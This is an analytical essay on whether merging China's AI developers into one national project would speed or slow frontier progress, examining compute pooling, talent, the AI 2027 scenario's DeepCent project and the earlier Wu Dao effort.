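# Whether consolidating Chinese AI labs would speed or slow frontier progress

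## What consolidation would mean and who would be consolidated

Consolidating Chinese AI labs would mean bringing separate developers under common direction. At least seven Chinese companies and several state-backed institutes train their own large general-purpose models, and they compete for the same chips, researchers and customers. Some forecasts of advanced AI assume that Beijing will merge the best of these developers into one national project and that China will then advance faster. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025.

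That assumption combines a prediction about what the Chinese government will do with a claim about research, that the same people and chips produce more under one management. The claim about research could be false even if the prediction came true. So the question is whether consolidation would speed or slow China's progress at the frontier, meaning the capability level of the world's best AI models at a given time.

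### Chips and people

Computing power, or compute, comes mostly from specialised chips, and a developer uses it for training, experiments and serving users. In a training run, thousands of linked chips adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model trains for weeks or months, first on a huge body of text and then on tasks where good answers earn a reward. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Before a run of that size, researchers test their ideas on small models, and most ideas fail. Every answer a released model gives also takes compute, so a popular model leaves less for developing its successor. Demand for K3 strained Moonshot's capacity within weeks of the model's release.

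Compute is short in China because US export controls restrict sales of the best chips, and domestic chips are weaker and scarce. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that practitioners at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026 described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the international leaders. They add that frontier training still relies largely on top-end Nvidia-class hardware that Chinese labs reach through offshore partners. How much of this hardware any one lab uses is disputed. A White House official accused Moonshot of training its K3 model on restricted Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). Money alone doesn't solve the shortage of domestic chips. DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a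 data centre in Inner Mongolia, but Huawei can supply only about 16,000 at first, according to 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026).

Because the stock is so mixed, analysts convert it into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Even that figure leaves out half of the story, since better methods reach the same capability with less compute. This is algorithmic progress, and the two factors multiply:

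effective compute = compute × efficiency of the methods

A lab with 20,000 H100 equivalents has as much effective compute as a rival with 40,000 if its methods are twice as efficient. Labs compete for researchers because they develop those methods.

China has no general shortage of AI researchers. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) reports that half of the world's top-tier AI researchers in 2025 were born there, though they may work elsewhere. But few people have experience of large training efforts, and those who do change jobs. DeepSeek's April 2026 report on its V4 model named nearly 300 authors and marked ten as having left. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) notes that the whole Chinese frontier industry sits within a two-hour flight, and companies offer millions to hire a rival's researcher.

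### Three degrees of consolidation

"Merging the labs" can describe quite different arrangements, and the gains and losses depend heavily on which one is meant.

The lightest form of consolidation is sharing findings. Developers tell one another what worked and what failed, but each keeps its own chips, staff and products. Chinese labs already do some of this voluntarily, through papers and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. But other labs can learn little about the training data from published weights, and nothing about the failed experiments. Suppose four labs have each found a different method that gets 1.2 times as much out of the same chips. If they trade methods and the gains multiply, each lab's multiplier rises from 1.2 to 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, which increases its effective compute by about 73 percent without any more chips. They would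 gain nothing from trading if all four had found the same method.

Pooling compute is a fuller form of consolidation. Suppose four labs each have the equivalent of 50,000 H100s and, purely for illustration, can each spare a fifth for their largest training run. They could do four separate runs on 10,000 each or one joint run on 40,000. The national total would not change, and the labs would still have to serve their users. But they could do a larger run than any of them could manage alone, and they could stop duplicating experiments.

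The sum assumes that the chips can work together, and often they can't. Training needs very fast links between chips, so clusters in different provinces can't simply be combined. Code written for Nvidia's CUDA software must be reworked to run well on CANN, Huawei's alternative. And Beijing has no obvious power to pool capacity that Chinese labs rent abroad. People have long disagreed about how much capacity is left to pool at home. In a debate staged by the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, one side argued that China lacked the advanced chips and would build big clusters if it had them. The sceptic replied that China did have chips, with over a million new ones estimated for 2024 alone, but had scattered them across small, often underused clusters.

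A full merger also puts staff under a single leadership that decides which experiments get chips, who works on what and when a model is ready. A researcher whose idea is rejected can no longer take it to the former competitor, and the leadership can no longer measure its performance against that competitor. Pooling compute doesn't require any of this, because rival teams can share a cluster and remain separate.

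### The developers in December 2026

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are internet giants that fund their AI work with revenue from shopping, advertising and games. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (Z.ai abroad) and MiniMax are younger and have no comparable business to fund them. The giants also generally have more users. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 382 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen has 167 million and DeepSeek has 130 million, according to an investor column by 星空下的烤包子 (2026) in *AI大模型*.

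| Developer (main models) | Ownership | Money | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Listed company | Own revenue; in early 2025 ChinaTalk reported a plan to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI hardware in three years | Own cloud, own chip designs |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | Private company | Own revenue | Own cloud |
| Tencent (Hy) | Listed company | Own revenue | Own cloud |
| DeepSeek (V4) | Private; the founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds over 75 percent | About 150 billion yuan from two rounds in 2026, by 动察Beating's count | Building its own data centres |
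| Moonshot (Kimi) | Private, with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors | Valued at $50 billion in the round that China Money Network described in September | Strained since K3 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | Listed in Hong Kong | Revenue of 954 million yuan and an adjusted loss of 1.96 billion in the first half of 2026, according to 星空下的烤包子 | Mostly rented |
| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong | Revenue of $117 million and an adjusted loss of $293 million in the same half-year, from the same column | Mostly rented |
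| State-backed institutes (Shanghai AI Lab, Pengcheng Lab) | Central and local government | Public budgets | Public computing centres |

The valuations swing a lot. Zhipu's stock market value fell from $95 billion in mid-June, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), to $66 billion by early September. State research money has come in much smaller amounts. ChinaTalk's sceptic put a national AI "megaproject" at $300 million, which ended up spread over dozens of small research projects, and cited a ministry programme that aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics chips each.

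The rivals in the table already share investors. Tencent has invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and Alibaba in Moonshot and Zhipu. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, has bought stakes in both Moonshot and DeepSeek. If Beijing wanted to bring the start-ups closer together, these shareholdings would be a natural place to start. They currently give investors little control, at least in DeepSeek's case. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) found from company records that the 31 new partners in DeepSeek's second round invested through a vehicle that Liang still controls.

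### Orders from the state and exits from the market

The number of developers can shrink without any decision in Beijing, as firms run out of money, give up training their own models or sell themselves to a bigger company. The start-up 01.AI had backed away from building foundation models by early 2025. Graylin, who saw more than 100 models on the Shanghai conference floor in 2025, found far fewer in 2026 and judged that "consolidation is well advanced." But The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big names from other parts of the technology industry that have started developing their own models. Takeovers can also be reversed. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that Manus, a maker of AI agents, split from Meta and raised more than $500 million as an independent company in October. The number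 of small developers is probably falling while the number of well-funded ones holds steady or grows.

Market consolidation differs from a state-ordered merger in ways that matter for the speed of progress. When a weak firm fails, its staff choose their next employer, its chips go to whoever will pay for them, and the surviving firms still have rivals. A state order could force strong firms to merge, assign their staff and end competition altogether. Evidence that weak developers are failing in the market is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a state merger of strong ones.

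As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Beijing has ordered any of these developers to merge. ChinaTalk found no "whole nation" effort to centralise resources in early 2025, and the measures reported since then fall short of one. In July 2026, Chinese authorities held talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In November, 郑's *数据“国家队”登场* (2026) reported on a new central state-owned company that is to supply data for large models. This makes the company a supplier to the labs, which remain separate.

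State investors provided about 27 percent of DeepSeek's second funding round, up from 2 percent of its first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Graylin and colleagues found that central and local governments were seeking shares in start-ups generally, and that firms with plans abroad were resisting because a state shareholder can be a liability there.

Yu calls the pattern "managed pluralism" and quotes an official slogan for it, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The companies' plans fit that description. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reports that DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai in 2027 and that Moonshot is aiming to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of that year. Neither the companies nor their new shareholders seem to expect a merger soon. Beijing could still change its policy, most likely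 in response to a crisis.

### The two arguments

The case for consolidation starts from the shortage of chips. If China can't buy or make enough of them, it should at least stop dividing them among a dozen developers, each of which trains a similar model, repeats the others' failed experiments and pays its own engineers to adapt its code to Huawei's hardware. Chinese commentators use the word *neijuan*, or involution, for rivalry so intense that everyone spends more effort for no collective gain. Lin cites the price war as the clearest example. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent in May 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, and margins across the industry collapsed. The discounts used up money that might have bought chips, and labs spend more bidding for researchers who already work on frontier models in China. A single project could use the best people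 and most of the domestic chips for one training run larger than any lab could attempt alone, and every useful finding would reach the whole staff at once.

The case against consolidation is that rivalry between labs produces progress. Lin argues that market forces drive China's rise in AI as much as state direction does. Separate labs try different approaches, so one lab's mistake doesn't set back the whole country. Researchers who can choose their employer and their questions can get around a mistaken manager. Many useful methods come from projects that staff start themselves, using compute without a plan or quota from above, and a national project with a budget to defend would find that hard to allow. It would also lose time, staff or quality to approvals, reporting, secrecy rules, internal politics and mandated suppliers. Yu describes a mild form of supplier mandate already in place,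 with procurement rules and informal guidance pushing state-linked data centres away from Nvidia. On this view, pooling would increase compute once, while the losses from slower algorithmic progress would recur every year.

### Catching up and leading

The two camps may also mean different things by "faster." China could catch up more quickly to a frontier others have already reached, or it could advance the frontier itself. The best Chinese models currently trail the best American ones by some months, a lag known as the capability gap, so for now most Chinese progress is catching up.

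A follower knows that the result is possible. It can study the leader's products and papers, skip many of the failed approaches and concentrate on engineering and scale, where a large pool of chips under one plan should help most. A leader doesn't know which idea will work, so the number of independent attempts probably matters more. The capability gap measures catching up, though it can shrink just because the leader slows down. The measure of leading is the date when any model in the world first reaches a given ability, and reproducing a known result in two years instead of four doesn't make that date earlier.

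## The merged Chinese project in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a merged Chinese project that tries to catch up throughout the story. The scenario runs month by month from mid-2025 until AI far surpasses people at every mental task. It follows two fictional companies: OpenBrain, the leading American developer, and DeepCent, a stand-in for whichever Chinese lab is strongest. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors, including the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland, aimed for predictive accuracy but admit that much of the scenario is guesswork.

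### From shared ideas to a single site

In the story, export controls and a lack of government support have left China with about 12 percent of the world's AI compute by mid-2026. DeepCent does impressive work with few chips but trails OpenBrain by about six months. China's leader has long distrusted software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party warn him that China can no longer ignore the race, and he starts to nationalise AI research.

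Within about a year, the labs go through all three degrees of consolidation. At first they share only ideas, because they are still finishing work already under way. By the end of 2026 they also share model weights (the trained parameters) and divide jobs among their data centres, so one campus might train a new base model while another runs experiments. Eventually the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent and move into guarded housing and offices at the Tianwan nuclear power station, where the government is building a huge data centre.

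At this point in the scenario, China has 3 million H100 equivalents, twice as many as a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million it has added, 800,000 come from two million Huawei chips, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia chips and 250,000 from about a million weaker chips that China imported legally. The collective uses almost half of the total. Much of the rest runs software such as recommendation algorithms for social networks, or sits in small clusters too scattered to be useful. The Tianwan site gets over 80 percent of new chips, rising to over 90 percent by the end of the year. It doesn't get all of them because companies have already placed large orders for other purposes and don't want to hand everything to the national effort.

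### The argument about compute

*Why America Wins*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, argues that pooling would help China because the compute in a single project matters more than the national total. The group estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had about 15 percent. But Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had only about 15 percent, OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. If China put 10 of its 15 percentage points into one project while American compute stayed scattered, that project would face a leading American company with 15 to 20 points, and China's fivefold national disadvantage would shrink to twofold or less. In a summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project likens the Tianwan site to a single top American lab.

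Other analysts share the premise. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million by the end of 2025. It argues that the main question is whether China can centralise enough of its compute.

The argument is hard to fault on chips, because a project with 10 percent of the world's compute can waste a lot of it and still have more left to use than a lab with 1 percent. Merging would help a company like Alibaba less, since it has its own cloud and presumably starts with more compute than DeepSeek had.

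AI 2027 calls rapid Chinese centralisation a conservative assumption, meaning that it errs in China's favour and that America's lead would be wider if China merged its labs more slowly. This follows only if merging helps China, which the scenario assumes and doesn't test. Its account of the merger includes no dispute over who is in charge and no researcher who quits because of it. The scenario does include some bureaucracy on the American side. The Defense Department's procurement process slows the department's work with OpenBrain, and tech leaders talk the president out of nationalising the company because they think nationalisation would ruin it.

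AI 2027's view of talent partly explains the omission. In its model, AI systems multiply the pool of top researchers a thousandfold, but progress speeds up only about 25-fold because experiments still need chips. By that measure, losing some good researchers in a merger hardly matters. But the case against consolidation is mostly about who chooses the experiments, which a count of researchers doesn't capture. If compute for experiments is the bottleneck, choosing the wrong ones slows progress more.

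In the essay, the AI Futures Project does accept one organisational drawback, that many researchers will quit if a government isolates them on a military base and bans their phones. Yet AI 2027 mentions no loss of speed when DeepCent's researchers move to a guarded site with its outside connections closed and its staff and systems in separate compartments.

### Merger or theft

The gap narrows from six months to two over the course of the story, but the timing suggests that the merger is not the reason.

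| Point in the story | The Chinese project's compute | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026, the merger begins | Almost half of China's 3 million H100 equivalents | China has about 12 percent of world compute | About six months |
| February 2027, China steals an American model | 2 million H100 equivalents at Tianwan, 40 percent of China's total | OpenBrain has twice as much as DeepCent | A few weeks, by implication |
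| August 2027 | 5 million at Tianwan, 60 percent of China's total, and another 15 percent elsewhere | China has 10 percent of world compute, OpenBrain 20 | Two months |

Soon after the merger begins, China is falling behind on algorithms. OpenBrain's AI assistants already speed up its algorithmic progress by 50 percent, and DeepCent's weaker models can't match that. So Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of OpenBrain's research and was still in training a month earlier. According to a background note in the copy of the scenario that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the thieves use an insider's credentials to copy the weights in 25 pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. Chinese spies had already been collecting OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets and occasionally its code for years, according to the same note.

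In AI 2027, China catches up almost entirely through the two-hour theft of OpenBrain's Agent-2 weights. Afterwards, the merger is nearly complete, DeepCent controls most of China's compute, and China goes from a few weeks behind to two months behind. By August it is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the gap to grow.

The merger still helps China in the scenario, because it makes the stolen model more useful and means China later falls behind more slowly. A stolen model needs chips to run on, and thousands of copies of Agent-2 are much more useful to a project with millions of H100 equivalents than to a lab with a small share of them. Russian spies also steal American algorithmic secrets, but Russia has no notable project that could use them. AI 2027 doesn't estimate how far behind China would be with only the theft or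 only the merger.

The theft also largely solves a problem with the pooled compute. DeepCent has more chips than OpenBrain, but they are of lower average quality and several makes, so its training code is slower, more complicated and more likely to fail. In the scenario, DeepCent uses the stolen Agent-2 to work on this problem, and within about a month its chips are working almost as efficiently as American ones. Real Chinese labs spend engineering time on the same problem, as Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai. They could probably use their own coding models for some of that work by now, so this step may depend less on theft than it seemed to in 2025.

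In AI 2027, DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain falls from six months in early 2026 to two months in August 2027, but it more than doubles when measured in research done. In early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress at 1.5 times the normal human rate, so six months amounts to about nine months of ordinary research. In August 2027, AI multiplies research speed by 10 at DeepCent and by 25 at OpenBrain. If DeepCent is two months behind, OpenBrain reached the tenfold rate around June and has gone at least that fast since, so its lead amounts to at least 20 months of ordinary research.

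### Which of the changes need a merger

In the AI 2027 scenario, the Chinese government backs the labs, the labs share what they know, the chips go to one place, and security tightens, all at the same time. A forecaster who credits all the benefits to the merger will overstate its effect.

Government support is the easiest factor to separate from the merger. The AI Futures Project estimates that compute costs Chinese companies around 60 percent more than it would without sanctions, and a subsidy could make up the difference for five labs as well as for one. Beijing could also give several labs land and electricity at a site like Tianwan. Neither more money nor a merger would produce more advanced chips, at least not quickly.

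In the scenario, the companies start sharing findings while they are still separate, so sharing doesn't require a full merger. Sharing may also add less than the scenario suggests. The AI Futures Project argues that algorithmic secrets leak constantly, since rivals read one another's papers, query one another's models and hire one another's staff. If that happens inside China too, official sharing would mainly add what doesn't leak, such as the details of failed experiments. Competitors also have the most reason to keep those details to themselves. A company that must report its findings to a rival can hand over its second-best ideas and say that the rest isn't ready. Common ownership would remove most of the motive for doing this, which is a better argument for a full merger than any argument about chips.

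Beijing could also secure the labs without merging them, by ordering each one to close its outside connections and vet its staff, though guarding one site would be cheaper than guarding seven. State agencies do the spying in the scenario, and they could pass a stolen model to several labs if they accepted a greater risk of exposure.

The largest possible training run requires a common authority over compute that can make every lab but one wait. That authority could rotate the big runs among competing teams without taking over their management. Under this arrangement, which AI 2027 does not include, China would have the large cluster and still keep several teams deciding independently what to train.

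### A Western ledger applied to China

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the same choice for the United States and its allies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Forethought, a research group, describes the note as rough, and it covers safety and political power as well as speed. On speed, Forethought sees combined compute as the main gain from centralising. The drawbacks it lists are more bureaucracy, less innovation because there would be fewer projects, and the risk that China would respond by trying to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought finds the net effect on speed unclear. It leans against a single project, but mainly because that would concentrate power, so its conclusion doesn't settle which arrangement is faster.

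Combining compute would probably bring a larger proportional gain for China than for the United States. In the scenario, the White House considers seizing the data centres of OpenBrain's competitors, which would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 percent to 50 percent, a 2.5-fold increase. Moving from DeepSeek's 1 percent to a national project's 10 percent would be a tenfold increase, before any loss from mixed chips.

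The argument about bureaucracy is harder to apply to China. Forethought suggests that China might centralise faster and more efficiently than the United States, and this may well be right because Chinese companies have fewer ways to resist. But a fast merger would not necessarily lead to fast research. The government could use the same power to make the merged lab use domestic chips or put a ministry's project ahead of its own experiments, either of which could slow research.

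Having fewer independent attempts should hurt China less while it is catching up, because it can still benefit from the ideas that American labs test. The loss would be much worse if American labs stopped publishing and tightened their security, or if China took the lead. Forethought adds that teams inside a single project might still race one another. That would preserve some competition, as long as the leadership gives each team chips and doesn't pick the winner in advance.

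China has more to lose than the United States from provoking its rival. It still depends on foreign chips and chipmaking equipment, so a visible national project would give Washington a reason to tighten export controls, leaving the project with fewer chips to pool. A merged project would also be easier to attack. In the scenario, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres, and more than half of China's AI compute is at one power station.

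Nuclear fusion may show what a field risks when it depends on very few projects. China, the European Union, the United States and four other partners are building ITER, an experimental reactor, in southern France. The partners committed to one enormous machine, which is many years behind its original schedule, and they can't easily switch if a better design appears before it is finished.

The comparison with AI is weaker than it first appears because a training run lasts only weeks or months, so a merged lab that chose a poor design could choose another for the next model. It's also hard to know whether a dozen well-funded rivals would have made faster progress on fusion, because the physics is difficult whoever is in charge. But the analogy gets stronger as training runs get bigger. A project that spends a year filling one site with chips and then uses most of them for a single model has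 committed to one design, as ITER did, and if that design fails, China has no other lab of comparable size to fall back on.

### The prediction against events

The merger was due to begin in mid-2026, and nothing like it is publicly visible in December. The scenario's figures have been more accurate than its political predictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents of compute were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. The scenario's total rises from 1.5 million in mid-2025 to 3 million in mid-2026, which would be about 2.25 million at the end of 2025. The scenario's six-month gap between Chinese and American models was also a reasonable guess. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says the best Chinese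 models trail American ones by "several months or more."

The scenario's assumption about Huawei looks less secure. Huawei's chips supply more than half of the compute that China adds in the year before the merger. Epoch AI puts Huawei's annual output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, and identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as the main bottleneck. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If few new chips arrive, an order to send 80 percent of them to one site would add little compute there.

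Missing its predicted date doesn't rule out the merger. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable indicators had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the roughly 15 months between the scenario's publication and the merger would become about 23, putting the merger in early 2027. This estimate assumes that Beijing responds only to AI capabilities, and the paper also rated most of the scenario's qualitative predictions as on schedule.

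A better test of the mechanism may come soon. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Beijing will panic when a Chinese lab matches Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability led the White House to adopt a form of licensing for frontier models. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have such a model before the end of 2026. If one appears and the government still leaves the labs separate, the scenario's account of what triggers a merger will be doubtful.

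The scenario had OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it in late 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised the lead among the top American companies to zero to two months. Several companies with separate staffs and chips had stayed almost level at the frontier, even though they presumably repeated many of one another's experiments. American companies can spare more resources for duplicated work than Chinese ones can, so this is only modest evidence that Chinese companies could do the same.

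The dates in *AI 2027* have been revised several times, but the merger has not changed so far. The scenario team's February 2026 review graded only the predictions for 2025. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines, reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers slipped to late 2029 and then moved about a year and a half earlier in April 2026. The company also found China "noticeably absent" from events and took this as a reason to expect China to play a smaller role, though it was writing before the predicted date of the merger and before Moonshot released Kimi K3. In July, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published a second scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), as a recommendation rather than a forecast. The original passage on the merger was still unchanged on the *AI 2027* website that month.

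## Wu Dao, the pooled model project of 2020 and 2021

China tried a mild form of pooling several years before *AI 2027* described a hypothetical full merger. In the autumn of 2020, a state-backed institute in Beijing gathered more than a hundred researchers, mostly from universities, to build a family of large models called Wu Dao. In June 2021, the institute announced that one Wu Dao model had 1.75 trillion parameters, more than any other model in the world. By 2023, people who had worked on Wu Dao were running competing companies, and the institute had turned to smaller models.

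### Who built it, and on whose computers

The institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), is a non-profit founded in November 2018 and sponsored by the Ministry of Science and Technology and the city of Beijing. Ding and Xiao (2023) explain in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* that the Chinese government had usually funded research through grants. BAAI and two similar labs, in Hangzhou and Shenzhen, instead pooled people, money and computers, an approach Ding and Xiao thought might suit models this expensive to build.

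Jie Tang, a Tsinghua professor who had co-founded Zhipu in 2019, led Wu Dao as BAAI's academic vice-president. He said in a podcast interview, transcribed in *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), that the project officially started in late September or early October 2020. OpenAI had released GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that Wu Dao set out to match, a few months earlier. Tang's team came from Tsinghua, Peking University, Renmin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*.

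They split the work by subject. The Wen Yuan branch built language models, and Wen Lan, centred on Renmin University, matched images with text. Wen Hui, which drew on Tang's lab, worked on reasoning and on generating text and pictures. Wen Su predicted protein structures. The Wu Dao 2.0 release also included M6, a model Alibaba developed jointly with Tsinghua.

BAAI supplied some of the compute. Most of the smaller models each ran on 64 to 512 ordinary Nvidia chips, while Tang's team used a Sunway supercomputer for the largest one. At the launch, *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI with a model of 1.75 trillion* (Du, 2021) reported that BAAI got access to national machines partly because some of its core members had worked on the state's supercomputing projects.

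The participants shared findings and data and pooled some compute, but they never merged. Tang kept his post at Tsinghua, and Alibaba remained a competitor. In the month Wu Dao 2.0 launched, Alibaba announced its own trillion-parameter model and said it wanted to build the world's leading general AI, according to *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022). The ministry and city that backed BAAI also backed a second institute for general AI in 2020, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*.

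### What 1.75 trillion parameters meant

The 1.75-trillion-parameter model had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it used only some of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). It was a mixture of experts, a design in which much of the network consists of parallel blocks called experts, and a small component called a gate selects a few of them for each token. GPT-3 is a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many reports took the tenfold parameter count to mean that the model was ten times as powerful, which doesn't follow when the designs differ in this way.

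Training compute therefore depends on the parameters in use and not on the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

A model can use far fewer parameters for each token than it has in total. Intern-S1-Pro, from Shanghai AI Lab, has a trillion parameters but uses 8 of its 512 experts at a time, or about 22 billion parameters, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). If Wu Dao's largest model had used the same share, it would have used about 38 billion parameters for each token, less than a quarter of GPT-3's 175 billion. The true share is unknown because no paper explains how the model worked. Ding and Xiao called Wu Dao 2.0 "overhyped", partly for that reason and partly because it was a series of separate models, while press reports had described a single system that could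 do everything from writing to protein folding.

The project looks much smaller in training compute than the headline suggested. The table shows training compute as a percentage of GPT-3's, based on Ding and Xiao's figures for every model except GLM-130B, whose percentage comes from the formula above.

| Model and release | Builders | Parameters | Training compute (GPT-3 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
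| GPT-3, May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 100 |
| Wen Yuan 1.0, December 2020 | BAAI, Tsinghua | 2.6 billion | 0.2 |
| Wen Lan 1.0, March 2021 | Renmin University, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 1 billion | 2 |
| Wen Hui 1.0, March 2021 | Tsinghua, BAAI and others | 11.3 billion | 0.04 |
| CogView, May 2021 | Tsinghua, Alibaba, BAAI | 4 billion | 9 |
| Largest Wu Dao 2.0 model, June 2021 | BAAI and partners | 1.75 trillion, mixture of experts | Unpublished |
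| Yuan 1.0, October 2021 | Inspur | 245 billion | 112 |
| GLM-130B, August 2022 | Tsinghua, Zhipu | 130 billion | About 99 |

These are rough estimates, but even if they were several times too low, the four Wu Dao models with known figures would together have used less compute than GPT-3. Four months after the Wu Dao 2.0 launch, Inspur, a server manufacturer outside the project, trained a model with more compute than GPT-3, so the pooled project didn't produce China's largest training run of 2021, at least among those with published figures.

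Parameter records were also easy to set. Google had reached 1.6 trillion in January 2021 with its Switch Transformer, another mixture of experts, so Wu Dao was 9 percent larger. Alibaba passed both in October with a 10-trillion-parameter version of M6. Ding and Xiao estimate that it had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used less than a fiftieth of the compute. Tang said that his team had run a 100-trillion-parameter model in June 2021 just to prove that they could, and stopped long before it finished learning. *BaGuaLu*, by Ma and Zhai, describes the engineering behind runs of this kind, which spread a 14.5-trillion-parameter model across an entire new Sunway supercomputer. Running a model that large was a feat of computing, but it doesn't show whether the model was any good.

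### Against the American models

Tang's team couldn't get access to GPT-3, so they never tested Wu Dao directly against it. Hecate He (2021) reported in *China's GPT-3?* that, according to BAAI, the first Wen Yuan model performed comparably to GPT-3 on 20 Chinese-language tasks. With 2.6 billion parameters and a five-hundredth of GPT-3's compute, the model would not have matched GPT-3 in general, but it may well have done so on selected Chinese tasks, since GPT-3's training text was overwhelmingly English.

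The project did better with images. OpenAI introduced DALL-E, which generates images from text, in January 2021. CogView followed in May, and its team reported better scores than DALL-E's on a standard test of how closely generated images resemble real ones. BAAI also reported beating OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN at matching images with English text. The developers ran these tests themselves, but they published CogView's code and put a demonstration online, so others could check. With 512 chips, a moderately sized team caught up quickly, copying and slightly improving on an American result within four months.

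Wu Dao also produced tools and data that other developers could use. Google's system for training mixtures of experts ran only on its own chips and software. *FastMoE* (2021) presented an open alternative for ordinary graphics chips, and the team adapted it to the supercomputer. Tsinghua reported that it ran 47 times faster than a naive version, which is a weak baseline. *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), which presents a competing system, noted that FastMoE still had no published results from a large training run. WuDaoCorpora, a huge collection of cleaned Chinese text, probably mattered more, because good Chinese training data was scarce.

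### From the institute to the companies

Zhipu was founded more than a year before Wu Dao began, although people sometimes describe it as a spin-off from the project. The company grew out of Tang's Knowledge Engineering Group at Tsinghua. In a talk translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang said that the group dropped its successful older lines of research in 2019 to work on large models. Caixin Global's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026) dates the company's full commitment somewhat later, after GPT-3 came out. On either account, Tang's researchers were moving towards large models before BAAI brought them into Wu Dao.

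Zhipu took part in Wu Dao 2.0 and then backed away from giant models because training them cost too much and took too long. In late 2021 it returned to models of over 100 billion parameters and, to save money, bought used graphics chips from game developers. The result was GLM-130B, which Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, trained between May and July 2022 on 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each. By the formula above, 130 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens come to about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, almost exactly GPT-3's total. (Ding and Xiao give about a seventh of that, apparently because they counted the 96 servers as 96 chips.)

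GLM-130B had less than a thirteenth of Wu Dao's headline parameter count, but it was dense, and this time the team compared it with GPT-3. It scored 5 points higher on predicting the last word of a passage and 0.9 points higher on a broad exam of academic knowledge. The team reused a good deal from Wu Dao, including the GLM training method, techniques for keeping training stable that it had first used in CogView, and WuDaoCorpora, which supplied much of the model's Chinese text. But GLM-130B arrived 27 months after GPT-3, and OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. In *GLM*, a set of slides from 2024, Tang conceded that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown his team to be a generation behind.

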